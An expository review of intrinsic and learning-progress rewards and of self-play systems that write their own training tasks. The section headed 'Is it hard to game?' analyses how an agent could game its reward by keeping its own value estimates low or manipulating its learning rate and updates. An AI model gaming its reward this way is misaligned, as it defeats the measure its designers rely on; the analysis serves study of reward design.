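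Ecoffet and colleagues compare the choice to one between two societies developing a technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including discoveries that make weapons easier to build. In the other, a central agency decides what everyone studies and who may know the results, so progress is slow. Ecoffet and colleagues do not know which arrangement between these extremes would be best. Experience with biological evolution does not settle the question either. Breeders made foxes tame within 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest damaged the environment and had no effect on the pest.

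Sheth and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between safety, speed and novelty, in which improving any two makes the third worse. They support this with examples but do not prove it, and a better testing method might improve safety without slowing discovery. Their practical proposals don't depend on the trade-off being unavoidable. Developers could keep exploration close to behaviour they know is safe, limit how much more complex each new output may be, and impose some permanent rules. They could also test the system throughout its life and let it act only in a closed environment while safety methods improve. Sheth and colleagues would allow more freedom in games and art than in robotics or medicine, where a failure may be irreversible.

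Limits on exploration, such as a rule against dropping plates, would matter even for the arm in the kitchen. Bengio and colleagues are more concerned with highly capable agents, and they propose removing the agency rather than limiting exploration. Their "Scientist AI" would learn to explain data and estimate the probability that a statement is true, but it would have no goals in the world. Unlike a curious agent, it could become better at predicting without earning reward for actions that bring it new data. It could also help scientists choose experiments by predicting what each one would reveal.

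People would still have to carry out those experiments, or at least decide which ones to run. Bengio and colleagues think this arrangement could greatly accelerate science. They also warn that someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and feeding back the results. For anyone persuaded by Hughes and colleagues' argument, an important question is whether a system that doesn't choose its own experiments can make discoveries as quickly as one that does.

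## Is a reward for learning different in kind from an ordinary reward?

Part of the safety worry is that a reward for learning seems to change as the agent learns, while an ordinary reward stays fixed. Suppose two robot arms each push a block ten centimetres to the left on identical tables. One arm has never pushed a block and the other has pushed thousands. A task reward for the block's final position gives both arms the same amount. A reward for learning progress might give the inexperienced arm 0.15 and the experienced one nothing. Everything outside the arms is the same, so no reward function based only on the table could produce both rewards.

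### Counting the learner as part of the state

The usual reply is that the state should include more than the table. Reinforcement learning theory requires a state to have the Markov property, meaning that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. In their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto allow states that are "entirely mental or subjective", such as having just been surprised. Barto adds that the "agent" of the theory is only the component of a robot that learns from reward, and that the rest of the robot, including whatever computes the reward, belongs to the environment.

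Let s be the arrangement of the table and θ the parameters of the arm's predictive model. If the state is the pair (s, θ), a push changes both parts, and the reward for learning is

$$r = e(\theta) - e(\theta')$$

where e is the model's error on a fixed set of test pushes, and θ and θ′ are the parameters before and after the update. The novice and the expert are now in different states, so it is no surprise that they receive different rewards. The formula itself never changes. Barto and colleagues came to a similar conclusion from an evolutionary perspective. They found no hard and fast features that separate intrinsic from extrinsic rewards, only a continuum between them.

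### What the larger state costs

The reply is mathematically sound, but it makes the agent's problem much bigger. Suppose the table has 100 squares and the arm earns 1 whenever it moves the block to a square for the first time. The block has only 100 possible positions, but the reward also depends on which squares the block has already visited. Counting both gives more than 10³¹ states. A neural network's parameters can take far more combinations of values.

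An arm with 100 states returns to each one often, so it can average the outcomes there. When the state includes θ, any learning changes the state, and the arm may never return to the same one, so it has to generalise from similar states.

If the designer leaves θ out, the arm instead receives a reward that shrinks for no reason it can observe. Say the same push earns 0.40, then 0.20, then 0.10. The average so far is 0.23, but the next push will earn 0.05. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) lists this among the limitations of exploration bonuses. An agent needs more data to learn a target that keeps changing, and its value estimates still reflect the old bonus after the reason for it has gone.

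As a compromise, Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, gave the agent a summary of whatever made its bonus change, such as a count of its visits to each place. In a maze whose goal lay 75 coordinated actions away, three of their learning algorithms came close to the best possible score only with this extra input. In DeepSea, another test of exploration, they compared their method with one that trains separate policies for exploring and for earning task reward. The separate-policy method did as well or better on the two smallest versions, but on the largest its best average score was 0.10, against 0.42 for an agent that could see its counts. Giving the agent a summary works well when a short one exists, but this is harder for a reward based on prediction error, where the part that changes is all the weights of a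 neural network.

Narvekar and Stone (2018), in *Learning Curriculum Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, used a learner's weights as the state. They trained a teacher program to choose which task the learner should practise next, with a penalty equal to the time the practice took. They say this is hard because the state space is continuous and very large, learning is partly random, and each action by the teacher means training the learner on a whole task. They still trained teachers for a grid world and a version of Ms. Pac-Man by grouping the weights into coarse features. Learners with these teachers reached the target at least as fast as learners trained with existing methods. But according to a survey, *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), training a separate teacher for each learner and task still takes a great deal of computation.

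### What a reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks a designer can specify with a reward that depends only on the current step. They considered three ways of describing a task, including as a set of acceptable policies, and proved that each allows tasks that no such reward can capture. One such task is to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

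A smaller example has two states, left and right, and two actions. The agent must choose a different action in each state, so two policies are acceptable. If a reward makes both policies optimal, then in each state both actions must lead to the highest possible total. An agent that chooses the same action in both states therefore also gets the highest total, even though this violates the task. The reward fails because the state doesn't include what the agent does elsewhere. The rule "Reward this push unless the arm already knows what will happen" fails for a similar reason when the state describes only the table.

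Abel and colleagues deliberately set aside how a reward affects the process of learning, so their results don't show which rewards an agent can learn from. They also gave examples of failure without the exact conditions for it, as *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out such conditions for goals expressed as preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions. If the preferences meet the four standard axioms of rational choice, each history h has a utility u(h), and a suitable reward always exists:

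$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Here h·t is the history h followed by one more step, t. The reward is the change in a score for the whole history, as in Schmidhuber's compression progress. Computing this reward generally requires a complete memory of the past.

A reward that depends only on the latest step requires a fifth axiom. Under this axiom, putting the same step before any two possible futures may shrink the difference in their utility, but only by a factor that depends on the step, not the futures.

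A preference for learning breaks this rule. Suppose an arm learns 0.15 from its first push, 0.20 from its first lift, and nothing from waiting or repeating an action. Pushing is then better than waiting by 0.15, and lifting is better than waiting by 0.20. If a push is added before each of the three options, another push teaches nothing, so pushing and waiting are equally good and the factor must be 0. But lifting is still better than waiting by 0.20, which requires a factor of 1, so no single factor fits both comparisons.

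The contradiction disappears if the observations include what the arm has learned, because a novice's push and an expert's push then count as different steps. Bowling and colleagues suggest the same enlargement of the state for a risk-averse agent. A reward for learning is therefore an ordinary reward when it is defined over the table and the learner together, though it differs in kind from any reward defined over the table alone.

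### A learning reward that leaves the goal alone

In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) use the agent's whole history as the second part of the state, since it contains everything the agent could have learned. They split the state's value into what the agent's position would be worth if it had learned nothing and what its knowledge adds. Watching a noisy television gives the agent a lot of information, but that information adds no value if it can't help the agent earn more task reward.

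They then asked when a designer can add a reward for learning without changing which behaviour is best. Let φ(h) be any score for the history, such as how certain the agent has become about its surroundings. The added reward is

$$F_t = \gamma\,\varphi(h_t) - \varphi(h_{t-1})$$

In the discounted sum of these rewards, every later score is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Only the score of the starting history remains, and the agent can't change that. The best way to learn under the combined reward is therefore also the best under task reward alone. Lidayan and colleagues prove that only rewards of this form guarantee this for every problem. The cancellation also means that, if φ is bounded, an agent with no task reward would get the same total over an endless run whatever it did, so a reward for learning in this form can guide an agent towards a goal but can't serve as the goal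 itself.

Their experiment gave agents ten pulls on a bandit with two levers, which paid out with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The score φ counted how many times the agent had pulled whichever lever rewarded it first. Adding the change in this score to the reward sped up meta-learning, and the agents still reached the best strategy. When the researchers used the count itself as the reward, the agents kept pulling that lever even when it was the worse one.

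### Gershman's two levels

Gershman accepts that his agents could be described with one enlarged state, but he prefers to divide the problem into two levels. At the lower level, the agent pursues a goal and receives a reward of 1 in the goal state and 0 everywhere else. At the upper level, an action is the choice of the next goal, and the state consists of the current goal and the features of the agent that matter for choosing goals. A subjective function is the value function of the upper level. Because it depends on the agent's features, two agents in the same room can value the same goal differently.

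The division makes the problem easier to solve. With 100 block positions and 100 goals, there are 10,000 combinations, but once the arm has chosen a goal, it has to plan over only 100 positions. But it may persist with a bad goal. Gershman notes that people do this too, and that persistence can help when many goals compete for attention.

Many subjective functions would fit this framework, so he proposes five criteria for a good one:

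1. The agent should cover a broad range of goals and not cycle among a few.
2. It should expand that range efficiently, by choosing goals it can achieve and moving on once it has achieved them.
3. The upper level should reuse computations that the lower level already performs.
4. The agent should find it hard to raise its score by deceiving itself.
5. The function should be robust to difficult design choices about the state, such as whether it includes hunger.

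### Expected prediction error

His candidate is expected prediction error, the discounted sum of the prediction errors that the agent will meet while pursuing a goal. Write V̂ for the agent's estimate of value, with a number for the time step. The first three terms are

$$\begin{aligned}
\delta_0 &= R_0 + \gamma \hat V_1 - \hat V_0\\
\gamma\delta_1 &= \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 \hat V_2 - \gamma \hat V_1\\
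\gamma^2\delta_2 &= \gamma^2 R_2 + \gamma^3 \hat V_3 - \gamma^2 \hat V_2
\end{aligned}$$

When we add the lines, γV̂₁ in the first cancels −γV̂₁ in the second, γ²V̂₂ in the second cancels −γ²V̂₂ in the third, and so on. The rewards add up to the true value, V, which is what the policy will really earn on average. The last estimate shrinks to nothing because of the discount, provided the estimates are bounded. That leaves

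$$U_g(s) = V_g(s) - \hat V_g(s)$$

V̂₁ cancels only if it has the same value in both lines, so Gershman assumes the estimates stay fixed, or change very slowly, while the agent computes the errors.

For a single goal, the frozen estimate is a constant, so the policy that maximises U also maximises ordinary value. The difference between the two matters when the agent compares goals.

| Goal | True value | Estimate | Expected prediction error |
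|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking two blocks, not yet learned | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Stacking two blocks, once learned | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Nudging a block, already mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| An impossible tower | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The agent therefore chooses stacking over the easy nudge, and loses interest in stacking once its estimate is right.

But the agent can't calculate the 0.5 in advance, because if it knew the true value it would already have corrected its estimate. Gershman says the upper level must predict which goals will bring positive errors, which is also something to learn. The score also rewards learning only when the correction is upward. A goal worth 0.3 that the arm estimates at 0.8 offers as large a correction as stacking but scores −0.5, so the arm avoids it and may never discover its mistake. Gershman considers this preference for positive errors an advantage, because an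 agent that sought every kind of surprise could spend much of its time in unpleasant states. He also links the preference to people at risk of Huntington disease, who tend to underestimate their risk and avoid the test.

### Is it hard to game?

Gershman considers two ways an agent could cheat. It could make everything rewarding, but its estimates would rise to match and its score would fall to 0. Or it could learn slowly to keep its estimates too low. An arm whose estimate for stacking stays at 0.3 scores 0.5 every time it chooses that goal, or 5 over ten choices. An arm that halves its error after each choice scores 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, for a total that never exceeds 1. Gershman replies that slower learning reduces value, so an agent that cheats this way loses reward.

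This assumes that an agent with low estimates acts badly, which isn't always true. Suppose the arm knows two ways to stack the blocks, worth 0.8 and 0.6, and estimates them at 0.3 and 0.1. It still picks the better one, because its choice depends only on which estimate is higher. It gets the full value of 0.8 and keeps scoring 0.5, the difference between that value and its estimate. Slowing down all learning would probably hurt the arm, but underestimating everything by the same amount doesn't have to.

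The answer also depends on how much value counts. In a more general version, Gershman mixes value and expected prediction error, with a weight α on value:

$$\alpha V + (1-\alpha)U = V - (1-\alpha)\hat V$$

With α at 0.2, an arm that has learned to stack scores 0.16. An arm that cheats by keeping its estimate at 0.3 scores V − 0.24, where V is its true value. It therefore gains by cheating as long as V stays above 0.40, even if it loses almost half its value. With α at 0.9, the arm no longer gains by cheating once V drops below 0.75. But it also prefers nudging the block, which scores 0.81, to learning to stack, which scores 0.77. Raising α to discourage cheating thus brings back the habit of returning to easy goals, which expected prediction error was supposed to correct. Gershman suggests in a footnote that people may differ in α, and therefore in how prone they are to self-deception.

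Finally, the agent must not be able to set its own estimates. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent so that the agent can't change it arbitrarily, but here the agent's own estimate is part of the score. If a fixed rule updates the estimates, the arm can influence them only through the experiences it chooses. An agent that could adjust its own learning rate, or delay the next update of the frozen estimates, would have a direct way to keep its score up. Unlike meta-gradient methods, Gershman's design has no task score to correct this.

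Gershman's paper reports no computational experiments, and its evidence comes mostly from psychology and neuroscience. In one gambling study, people's happiness from moment to moment followed their recent prediction errors. In another, four- and five-year-olds asked to fetch a pencil mostly took one within easy reach, while those invited to play tended to jump for a higher one. Both results fit his theory, but children might also jump because they are getting better at it, or because jumping is fun. Gershman leaves open which settings would make an agent cover many goals, and whether the method would work with a very large number of them.

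## Can task difficulty stand in for learning?

Gershman's agents have to predict which goals will bring positive errors. Similarly, a language model that writes its own exercises has to predict which ones it will learn from. Training the model on each candidate exercise and then testing it again would measure this directly, but that is slow. Most designers use a difficulty reward instead, because a few attempts are enough to estimate an exercise's solve rate.

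### How Absolute Zero works

By early 2025, developers were using reinforcement learning to train language models on maths and coding problems with checkable answers, but people still had to write or collect the problems. Zhao and colleagues doubted that people could keep supplying them as models improved. Their Absolute Zero system, from May 2025, starts with a pretrained language model and one example program, which returns its input unchanged. It then repeats five steps.

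1. As proposer, the model sees six of its earlier tasks and writes a different one, usually a short Python program with an input.
2. Python runs the program to get the correct output. A data gate rejects programs that crash, use forbidden modules or give different outputs on two runs.
3. As solver, the model attempts the task eight times, and the solve rate determines the proposer's reward.
4. The solver gets 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format.
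5. An update makes the better-rewarded outputs more likely in both roles. It compares each output's reward with the average for that role and type of task.

Suppose the program adds up the squares of the odd numbers in a list. With the input [1, 2, 3], it returns 10. In a deduction task, the solver is given the program and the input and has to predict the 10. In an abduction task, it is given the program and the 10 and has to find any input that produces 10, so [3, 1] is also correct. In an induction task, it is given a description and a few inputs with their outputs, and has to write a program that also works on examples it wasn't given.

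### What the proposer's reward favours

Zhao and colleagues' formula, 1 minus the solve rate s, gives the proposer the highest reward for a task that the solver manages only once in eight attempts, although they write that tasks of "moderate difficulty" are rewarded most. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, also place the peak of this reward near a solve rate of 0. Two common alternatives peak at a solve rate of one half.

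| Solve rate | Absolute Zero: 1 − s | Variance: s(1 − s) | Distance from the extremes: 1 − \|2s − 1\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 7/8 | 0.125 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The columns use different scales, so the useful comparison is how each ranks the tasks. Absolute Zero's formula gives a task solved once in eight attempts 1.75 times the reward of one solved four times, while the variance formula gives the same task less than half the reward of the other.

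In practice the difference is smaller, because eight attempts give only a rough estimate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, Absolute Zero's average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] = (1-p) - (1-p)^8$$

The last term is the chance that all eight attempts fail, in which case the proposer gets 0 instead of 1. A task with a true success rate of 1/8 fails all eight attempts about a third of the time, so its average reward is 0.53, barely more than the 0.50 for a task with a rate of 1/2. The average reward is highest at a success rate of about 26%. With 64 attempts, it would be highest at about 6%, so measuring the solve rate more accurately would push the proposer towards harder tasks.

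### Why variance is linked to learning

Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) explain in *LILO* why success variance might predict learning. Many training algorithms compare each attempt's reward, here 1 for success and 0 for failure, with the average for the same question. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its reward is 0.875 above the average and the other seven are each 0.125 below. If four succeed, every reward differs from the average by 0.5. The mean squared difference is 0.11 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. This is the success variance, s(1 − s), where s is the success rate. When all the attempts have the same result, there is no difference to learn from.

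Under some simplifying assumptions, Foster and colleagues show that the improvement from one small update is at most about

$$\beta\, C\, s(1-s)$$

Here β is the size of the update, and C measures how sensitive the model's answer probabilities are to its parameters. Foster and colleagues write in the abstract of their conference paper that their theory proves the method maximises expected improvement, but the theorem in their preprint establishes only this upper limit. A question with a solve rate of one half has a high limit, but the model may still learn nothing from it. The limit does not apply to algorithms that divide the differences by their standard deviation, as one popular method does.

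Suppose a program scrambles its input so thoroughly that the solver can only guess whether the output is odd or even. The solve rate will stay near one half however long the solver trains. The variance formula gives this task its maximum reward, and Absolute Zero's formula gives it 0.5. This is the noisy television problem again, because Absolute Zero's reward, 1 − s, is the solver's error rate, except that tasks the solver never solves earn no reward. Absolute Zero bans Python's modules for random numbers and hashing, which removes the simplest versions of the problem.

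Predicting solve rates to reduce the number of attempts adds another source of error, as *Goldilocks RL* (2026) points out. Suppose a predictor can't distinguish questions the model always solves from questions it never solves. If the two types are equally common, the predictor estimates a solve rate of one half for every question, which is correct on average. The variance formula then gives 0.25 for each question, although the true variance is 0.

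Difficulty nevertheless works well for choosing among questions that people have written. Foster and colleagues had the model try each question eight times, in a pool usually four times as large as they needed, and trained it on the questions whose results had the highest variance. Across five combinations of algorithm and dataset, this raised final test accuracy by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points. In one of them, training on competition maths, the model matched the ordinary method's best accuracy in 2.5 times fewer steps. Each step took 280 seconds instead of 220, so training was about twice as fast overall. However, people had already ensured that the questions in these experiments were worth learning from, which isn't guaranteed when a system writes its own questions and is rewarded only for their difficulty.

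### What the difficulty reward added

Zhao and colleagues trained two models with seven billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B and a version specialised for code, and tested them on three coding benchmarks and six maths benchmarks. The table also includes Open-Reasoner-Zero, which other researchers trained from Qwen2.5-7B on human-written problems.

| Model | Human-written problems | Code | Maths | Average |
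|---|---|---|---|---|
| General version, before | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| General version, after Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Code version, before | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Code version, after Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

The 15-point gain in maths is striking because the model practised only on code. Absolute Zero's best average, which came from the code version, also beat that of every comparable model trained on human problems. When both started from the general version, however, Open-Reasoner-Zero did better than Absolute Zero. Among the code versions, larger models gained more from self-play, with 5.7 points at three billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion. A Llama model gained 3.2 points, though it occasionally produced worrying chains of reasoning.

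To measure what the proposer's reward contributed, Zhao and colleagues trained the general version only as a solver. It still wrote the tasks but received no reward for writing good ones. Its average score was 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full system, so it kept 5.6 of the 7 points the full system gained. The 1.4-point loss may be partly chance, since they report only one score for each variant and some of the benchmarks are small.

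The choice of tasks may still matter. Even without its reward, the proposer was told to write challenging tasks and could see its earlier ones, and because the same model played both roles, training the solver changed the proposer too. When the researchers stopped showing it earlier tasks, the average fell to 43.8. Dropping induction tasks had the same effect, and training on deduction alone reduced the average to 43.3. Each of these changes lowered the average more than removing the proposer's reward did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training one model in both roles may cause interference, which could hide some of the reward's value. They also tried bonuses for more complex or more varied programs, without a clear benefit.

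Changing the shape of the reward didn't help either. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, replaced Absolute Zero's formula with one that peaks at a solve rate of one half, and final validation accuracy fell by 2%. This suggests that the exact difficulty target matters less than the theory implies.

Yu and colleagues' comparison supports the same conclusion. Their system, R-Few, and an earlier one, R-Zero, both reward the proposer most for tasks the solver gets right half the time. R-Zero uses no human examples and treats the solver's majority answer as correct. R-Few sometimes shows the proposer human-written questions and trains the solver on them. With about 11,600 such questions, R-Few averaged 56.7 on nine benchmarks using an eight-billion-parameter model, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero and 52.8 for Absolute Zero. R-Few also filters the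 solver's tasks by difficulty, so the human questions may not account for the whole three-point lead over R-Zero. Yu and colleagues report that models trained by unguided self-play often stop improving early or get worse, because the tasks become less varied and the models reinforce their own mistakes.

### Does self-play go beyond the base model?

Self-play could raise scores by making a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, without teaching it to solve new ones. Suppose the original model solves a problem in 2% of attempts and training raises this to 40%. The trained model looks far better if each gets one attempt, but with 100 attempts, the original has an 87% chance of solving the problem at least once.

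Chae and colleagues tested for this by giving Absolute Zero's three- and seven-billion-parameter code models many attempts at coding and maths problems. The trained models did better than the originals with a few attempts but worse with many. The originals' advantage with many attempts was not statistically significant, so there is no firm evidence that the models lost any abilities through self-play, but there is also no sign that they gained any. Chae and colleagues think the variety of self-written tasks may help preserve what the original model could do.

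They also argue that this form of self-play can't go beyond the original model, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only solutions that the model sometimes produces. This conclusion is too strong if it means that the model can't gain new abilities. A language model gives almost every possible answer at least a tiny probability, and practice on easier tasks could make a very rare solution common enough to appear and earn a reward. Whether this happens depends on the tasks the proposer finds. The proposer did write harder tasks as training went on, but these two small models still showed no clear gain in what they could solve with many attempts.

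### Starting both models from random weights

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, avoid the question of what the original model already knew by starting from random parameters. They train two small networks, a generator that writes programs in a minimal programming language and a learner that tries to predict the programs' output one byte at a time. Every program in this language runs without errors, so they don't need the data gate that Absolute Zero uses to reject broken code. The language can in principle express any computable process, from simple counting to the structures found in text or music.

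At first, Cowsik and colleagues considered rewarding the generator for sequences that were hard to predict. They rejected this because a program can make any sequence harder by adding random bytes. Instead, they reward sequences related to what the learner has recently been learning:

$$r = \left|\,\nabla L(y;\theta_{\text{now}})\cdot P\,(\theta_{\text{past}}-\theta_{\text{now}})\,\right|$$

Here L is the learner's error on the sequence y, and the gradient, ∇L, shows how that error would change with each parameter. The learner's current parameters are θ_now, and its parameters halfway through its training so far were θ_past. P rescales the parameters as the learner's training algorithm does.

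Suppose the learner has two parameters and, since the halfway point, the first has risen by 2 while the second hasn't changed. This example leaves out P for simplicity. On a sequence that extends a familiar pattern, raising the first parameter by 1 reduces the error by 0.3, so the reward is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The error on a random sequence may depend strongly on the second parameter, but the reward is 0 because that parameter hasn't moved. The reward is also 0 for a sequence the learner has mastered, since small changes to either parameter don't affect the error.

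Without P, the formula approximates how much the learner's error on the sequence has changed since the halfway point, so it is much closer to absolute learning progress than to a difficulty reward. The program can calculate this reward without retraining the learner, even if the learner has never seen the sequence before.

The researchers tested the learner on real data without training it on any. They measured its error in bits per byte. Lower is better, and guessing evenly among all 256 possible bytes scores 8. The table gives results for learners with one million parameters under different rewards.

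| Test data | Full method | Same rewards, shuffled among programs | Reward for drop in error after one update | Random programs, no generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 5.96 | 7.40 | 7.75 |
| C source code | 4.16 | 4.79 | 6.37 | 7.92 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 3.26 | 4.14 | 7.09 |
| Images | 5.96 | 7.14 | 7.59 | 7.83 |
| DNA | 2.29 | 2.50 | 3.57 | 3.02 |

The full method did best on all five. But a version with shuffled rewards, which no longer identified useful programs, still achieved about three quarters of the full method's improvement over random programs on web text, and over a third on images. The shuffled version kept the generator and the steps that altered and reused earlier programs. As in Absolute Zero, much of the benefit seems to have come from the rest of the system rather than from rewarding the right tasks.

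Rewarding the actual drop in error after one update did worse than shuffling, and its results varied greatly between runs. This is a reason for caution about replacing difficulty with measured improvement, as SOAR and CompassPlay do for language models, although a single update is the noisiest way to measure improvement.

In the main experiments, with models of up to about 25 million parameters, error on most types of real data fell predictably with more computation. By round 512, the generator had also found programs for recognisable mathematical sequences, including Fibonacci-like, geometric, quadratic and cubic ones, while 164 million random programs contained none of these. Given enough examples in its input, the learner could reverse strings and look up paired values with almost perfect accuracy.

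The title's "zero" is slightly overstated, because Cowsik and colleagues used errors on real text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. Training on sequences from randomly generated grammars, a simpler method, worked better than self-play for text and code but worse for images and sound. Self-play may be most useful as preparation for ordinary training. A learner that started with self-play needed 320 million bytes of real audio to finish training, while one that started from random parameters needed 496 million. These figures leave out the computation used for self-play, and the two learners' errors differed much less at the end of training than at the start.

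### Long tasks

A solve rate is less useful when a task takes many steps. If a household robot has to find an apple, wash it and put it in the fridge, a solver that does everything except close the fridge scores 0, just like one that never finds the apple. The proposer may also set an impossible task, such as washing an apple in a house that has none. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by making the proposer do each task before setting it.

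The proposer explores a simulated environment, announces a task and carries it out. Along the way it can mark subtasks, and the program saves the environment's state at each one and at the end. The solver then starts from the same initial state with only a written description of the task. Its reward is 1 if it reaches the saved final state, and otherwise the fraction of subtasks it completed. Suppose eight solvers all fail at a task with four subtasks, but some complete one and others complete three. Their rewards are 0.25 and 0.75, so the algorithm can still learn from the difference.

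The proposer's difficulty reward is 1 − |2s − 1|, where s is the fraction of solvers that complete the whole task, so it peaks when half of them succeed. The proposer also earns a small bonus for each distinct subtask and for using a wider range of actions. It could add pointless subtasks to collect the bonus, but Liu and colleagues found that a larger share of its actions contributed to the final task when it used subtasks.

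They tested the system on ALFWorld (a text-based household), ScienceWorld (a simulated science lab), and AppWorld (where an agent operates several connected apps). They used a model with 4 billion parameters in the first two environments and one with 30 billion in AppWorld. The table shows the percentage of test tasks the system completed.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
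| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| R-Zero | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Self-Challenging, with an untrained proposer | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

In AppWorld, Explorer-Zero came within three points of training on human-written tasks, which took AppWorld's creators months to produce. Combining the two approaches worked best in every case, though the combined version trained for 200 more steps.

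The Self-Challenging system did much better than R-Zero in ALFWorld even though its proposer never learned. That proposer uses tools to explore the environment before writing a task, which R-Zero's proposer does not do. Liu and colleagues' own comparisons also suggest that exploring first matters. In AppWorld, a version whose proposer wrote tasks without exploring reached 29.5%. Letting the proposer explore and carry out its tasks, which showed that they were possible, raised this to 45.8%. Adding subtasks, which let the solver earn partial credit, raised it to 59.7%. These comparisons don't isolate the difficulty reward, so its contribution is unknown.

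## Can improvement be measured and paid for directly?

Rewards based on measured improvement are meant to favour tasks the solver learns from, not just tasks of a certain difficulty. *Reinforcement Teaching* (Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues, 2022) used a learner's progress to shape the reward of a program that taught it.

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, using a language model that wrote its own study notes. The model read a passage and listed its implications, and the program trained it on that list. The program then removed the passage, asked questions about it, and reinforced the notes that had led to the best answers. The questions came with the passages and were not written by the model. Accuracy after training on the notes rose from 39.7% before this reinforcement to 47.0% after it. Each reward took 30 to 45 seconds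 to compute because it required a small training run.

### How SOAR rewards the proposer

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, applied this idea to problems that a model almost never solves, where ordinary reinforcement learning has few correct answers to reward. Their system, SOAR, uses the three-billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They collected competition maths problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts and kept half for the final test.

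One copy of the model becomes the proposer and another the solver. The proposer's prompt lists some broad topics, such as algebra and geometry, and asks for an original problem with its answer. It never shows the proposer any of the hard problems. In each round the proposer writes four sets of 64 problems. For every set, the program trains four separate copies of the solver for ten steps and tests them on 64 of the real hard problems. The reward for a set X is

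$$R(X) = \text{Acc}(\theta'_X, Q) - \text{Acc}(\theta, Q)$$

where Q is the sample of real problems, θ the solver before training, and θ′ the solver after training on X. The program averages this gain over the four copies and gives the same reward to all 64 problems in the set.

Suppose the solver gets 1 of the 64 real problems right before training.

| Set | Real problems solved by each copy | Average gain | Reward |
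|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 1 problem | 0.016 |
| B | 1, 1, 0, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2, 1, 2, 1 | 0.5 problems | 0.008 |
| D | 4, 2, 3, 1 | 1.5 problems | 0.023 |

The proposer becomes more likely to write problems like those in set D. The rewards are tiny and noisy, since one extra correct answer from one copy changes a set's reward by 0.004.

After each round the solver normally returns to its earlier state. But if the average reward over the last three rounds exceeds 0.01, the program promotes one of the trained copies to be the new starting point. It chooses the copy with the middle result from the set with the highest reward. The average in the table is 0.012, so three rounds like this would lead to a promotion. Later problems then have to improve a better solver. In a run on HARP, one of the collections of competition problems, the reward dropped after a promotion and recovered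 as the proposer found new problems that helped.

A reward for improvement can favour a bad start, as the wrist-angle example showed. SOAR avoids this within a round because all four sets start from the same solver. The proposer's learning algorithm compares each set with the average of the other three, so the starting score cancels out. Set D is one problem ahead of the others whether we compare gains (1.5 against 0.5) or final scores (2.5 against 1.5). The starting score matters for promotion, but the proposer learns only which problems produce the best solver results after training.

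### What the problems were worth

SOAR had at most four promotions in a run of up to 200 rounds. Sundaram and colleagues collected the problem sets that led to promotions, between 128 and 256 problems in all, and trained new solvers on them together with the real hard problems. The table shows each solver's pass@32, the percentage of held-out hard problems it got right at least once in 32 attempts.

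| Training | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| Hard problems only, four times the compute | 12.4 | – |
| With problems from a difficulty-rewarded proposer | 14.1 | 9.6 |
| With SOAR's problems | 18.9 | 12.3 |
| With 128 human-written problems from MATH | 21.8 | 11.9 |

SOAR's problems raised scores above those from direct training by 9.3 points on MATH and 4.2 points (before rounding) on HARP. Giving direct training four times the compute added only 2.8 points on MATH. On OlympiadBench, which SOAR had not trained on, problems from the MATH runs raised the score from 6.9 to 10.6, and problems from the HARP runs raised it to 12.0.

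The MATH and HARP figures for SOAR's problems come from two runs on each dataset, chosen because they had several promotions. This choice could have inflated the figures, but new problems sampled from all four trained proposers did about as well on MATH (19.1) and slightly worse on HARP (11.2). Results also varied between solvers, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points for SOAR's problems on MATH.

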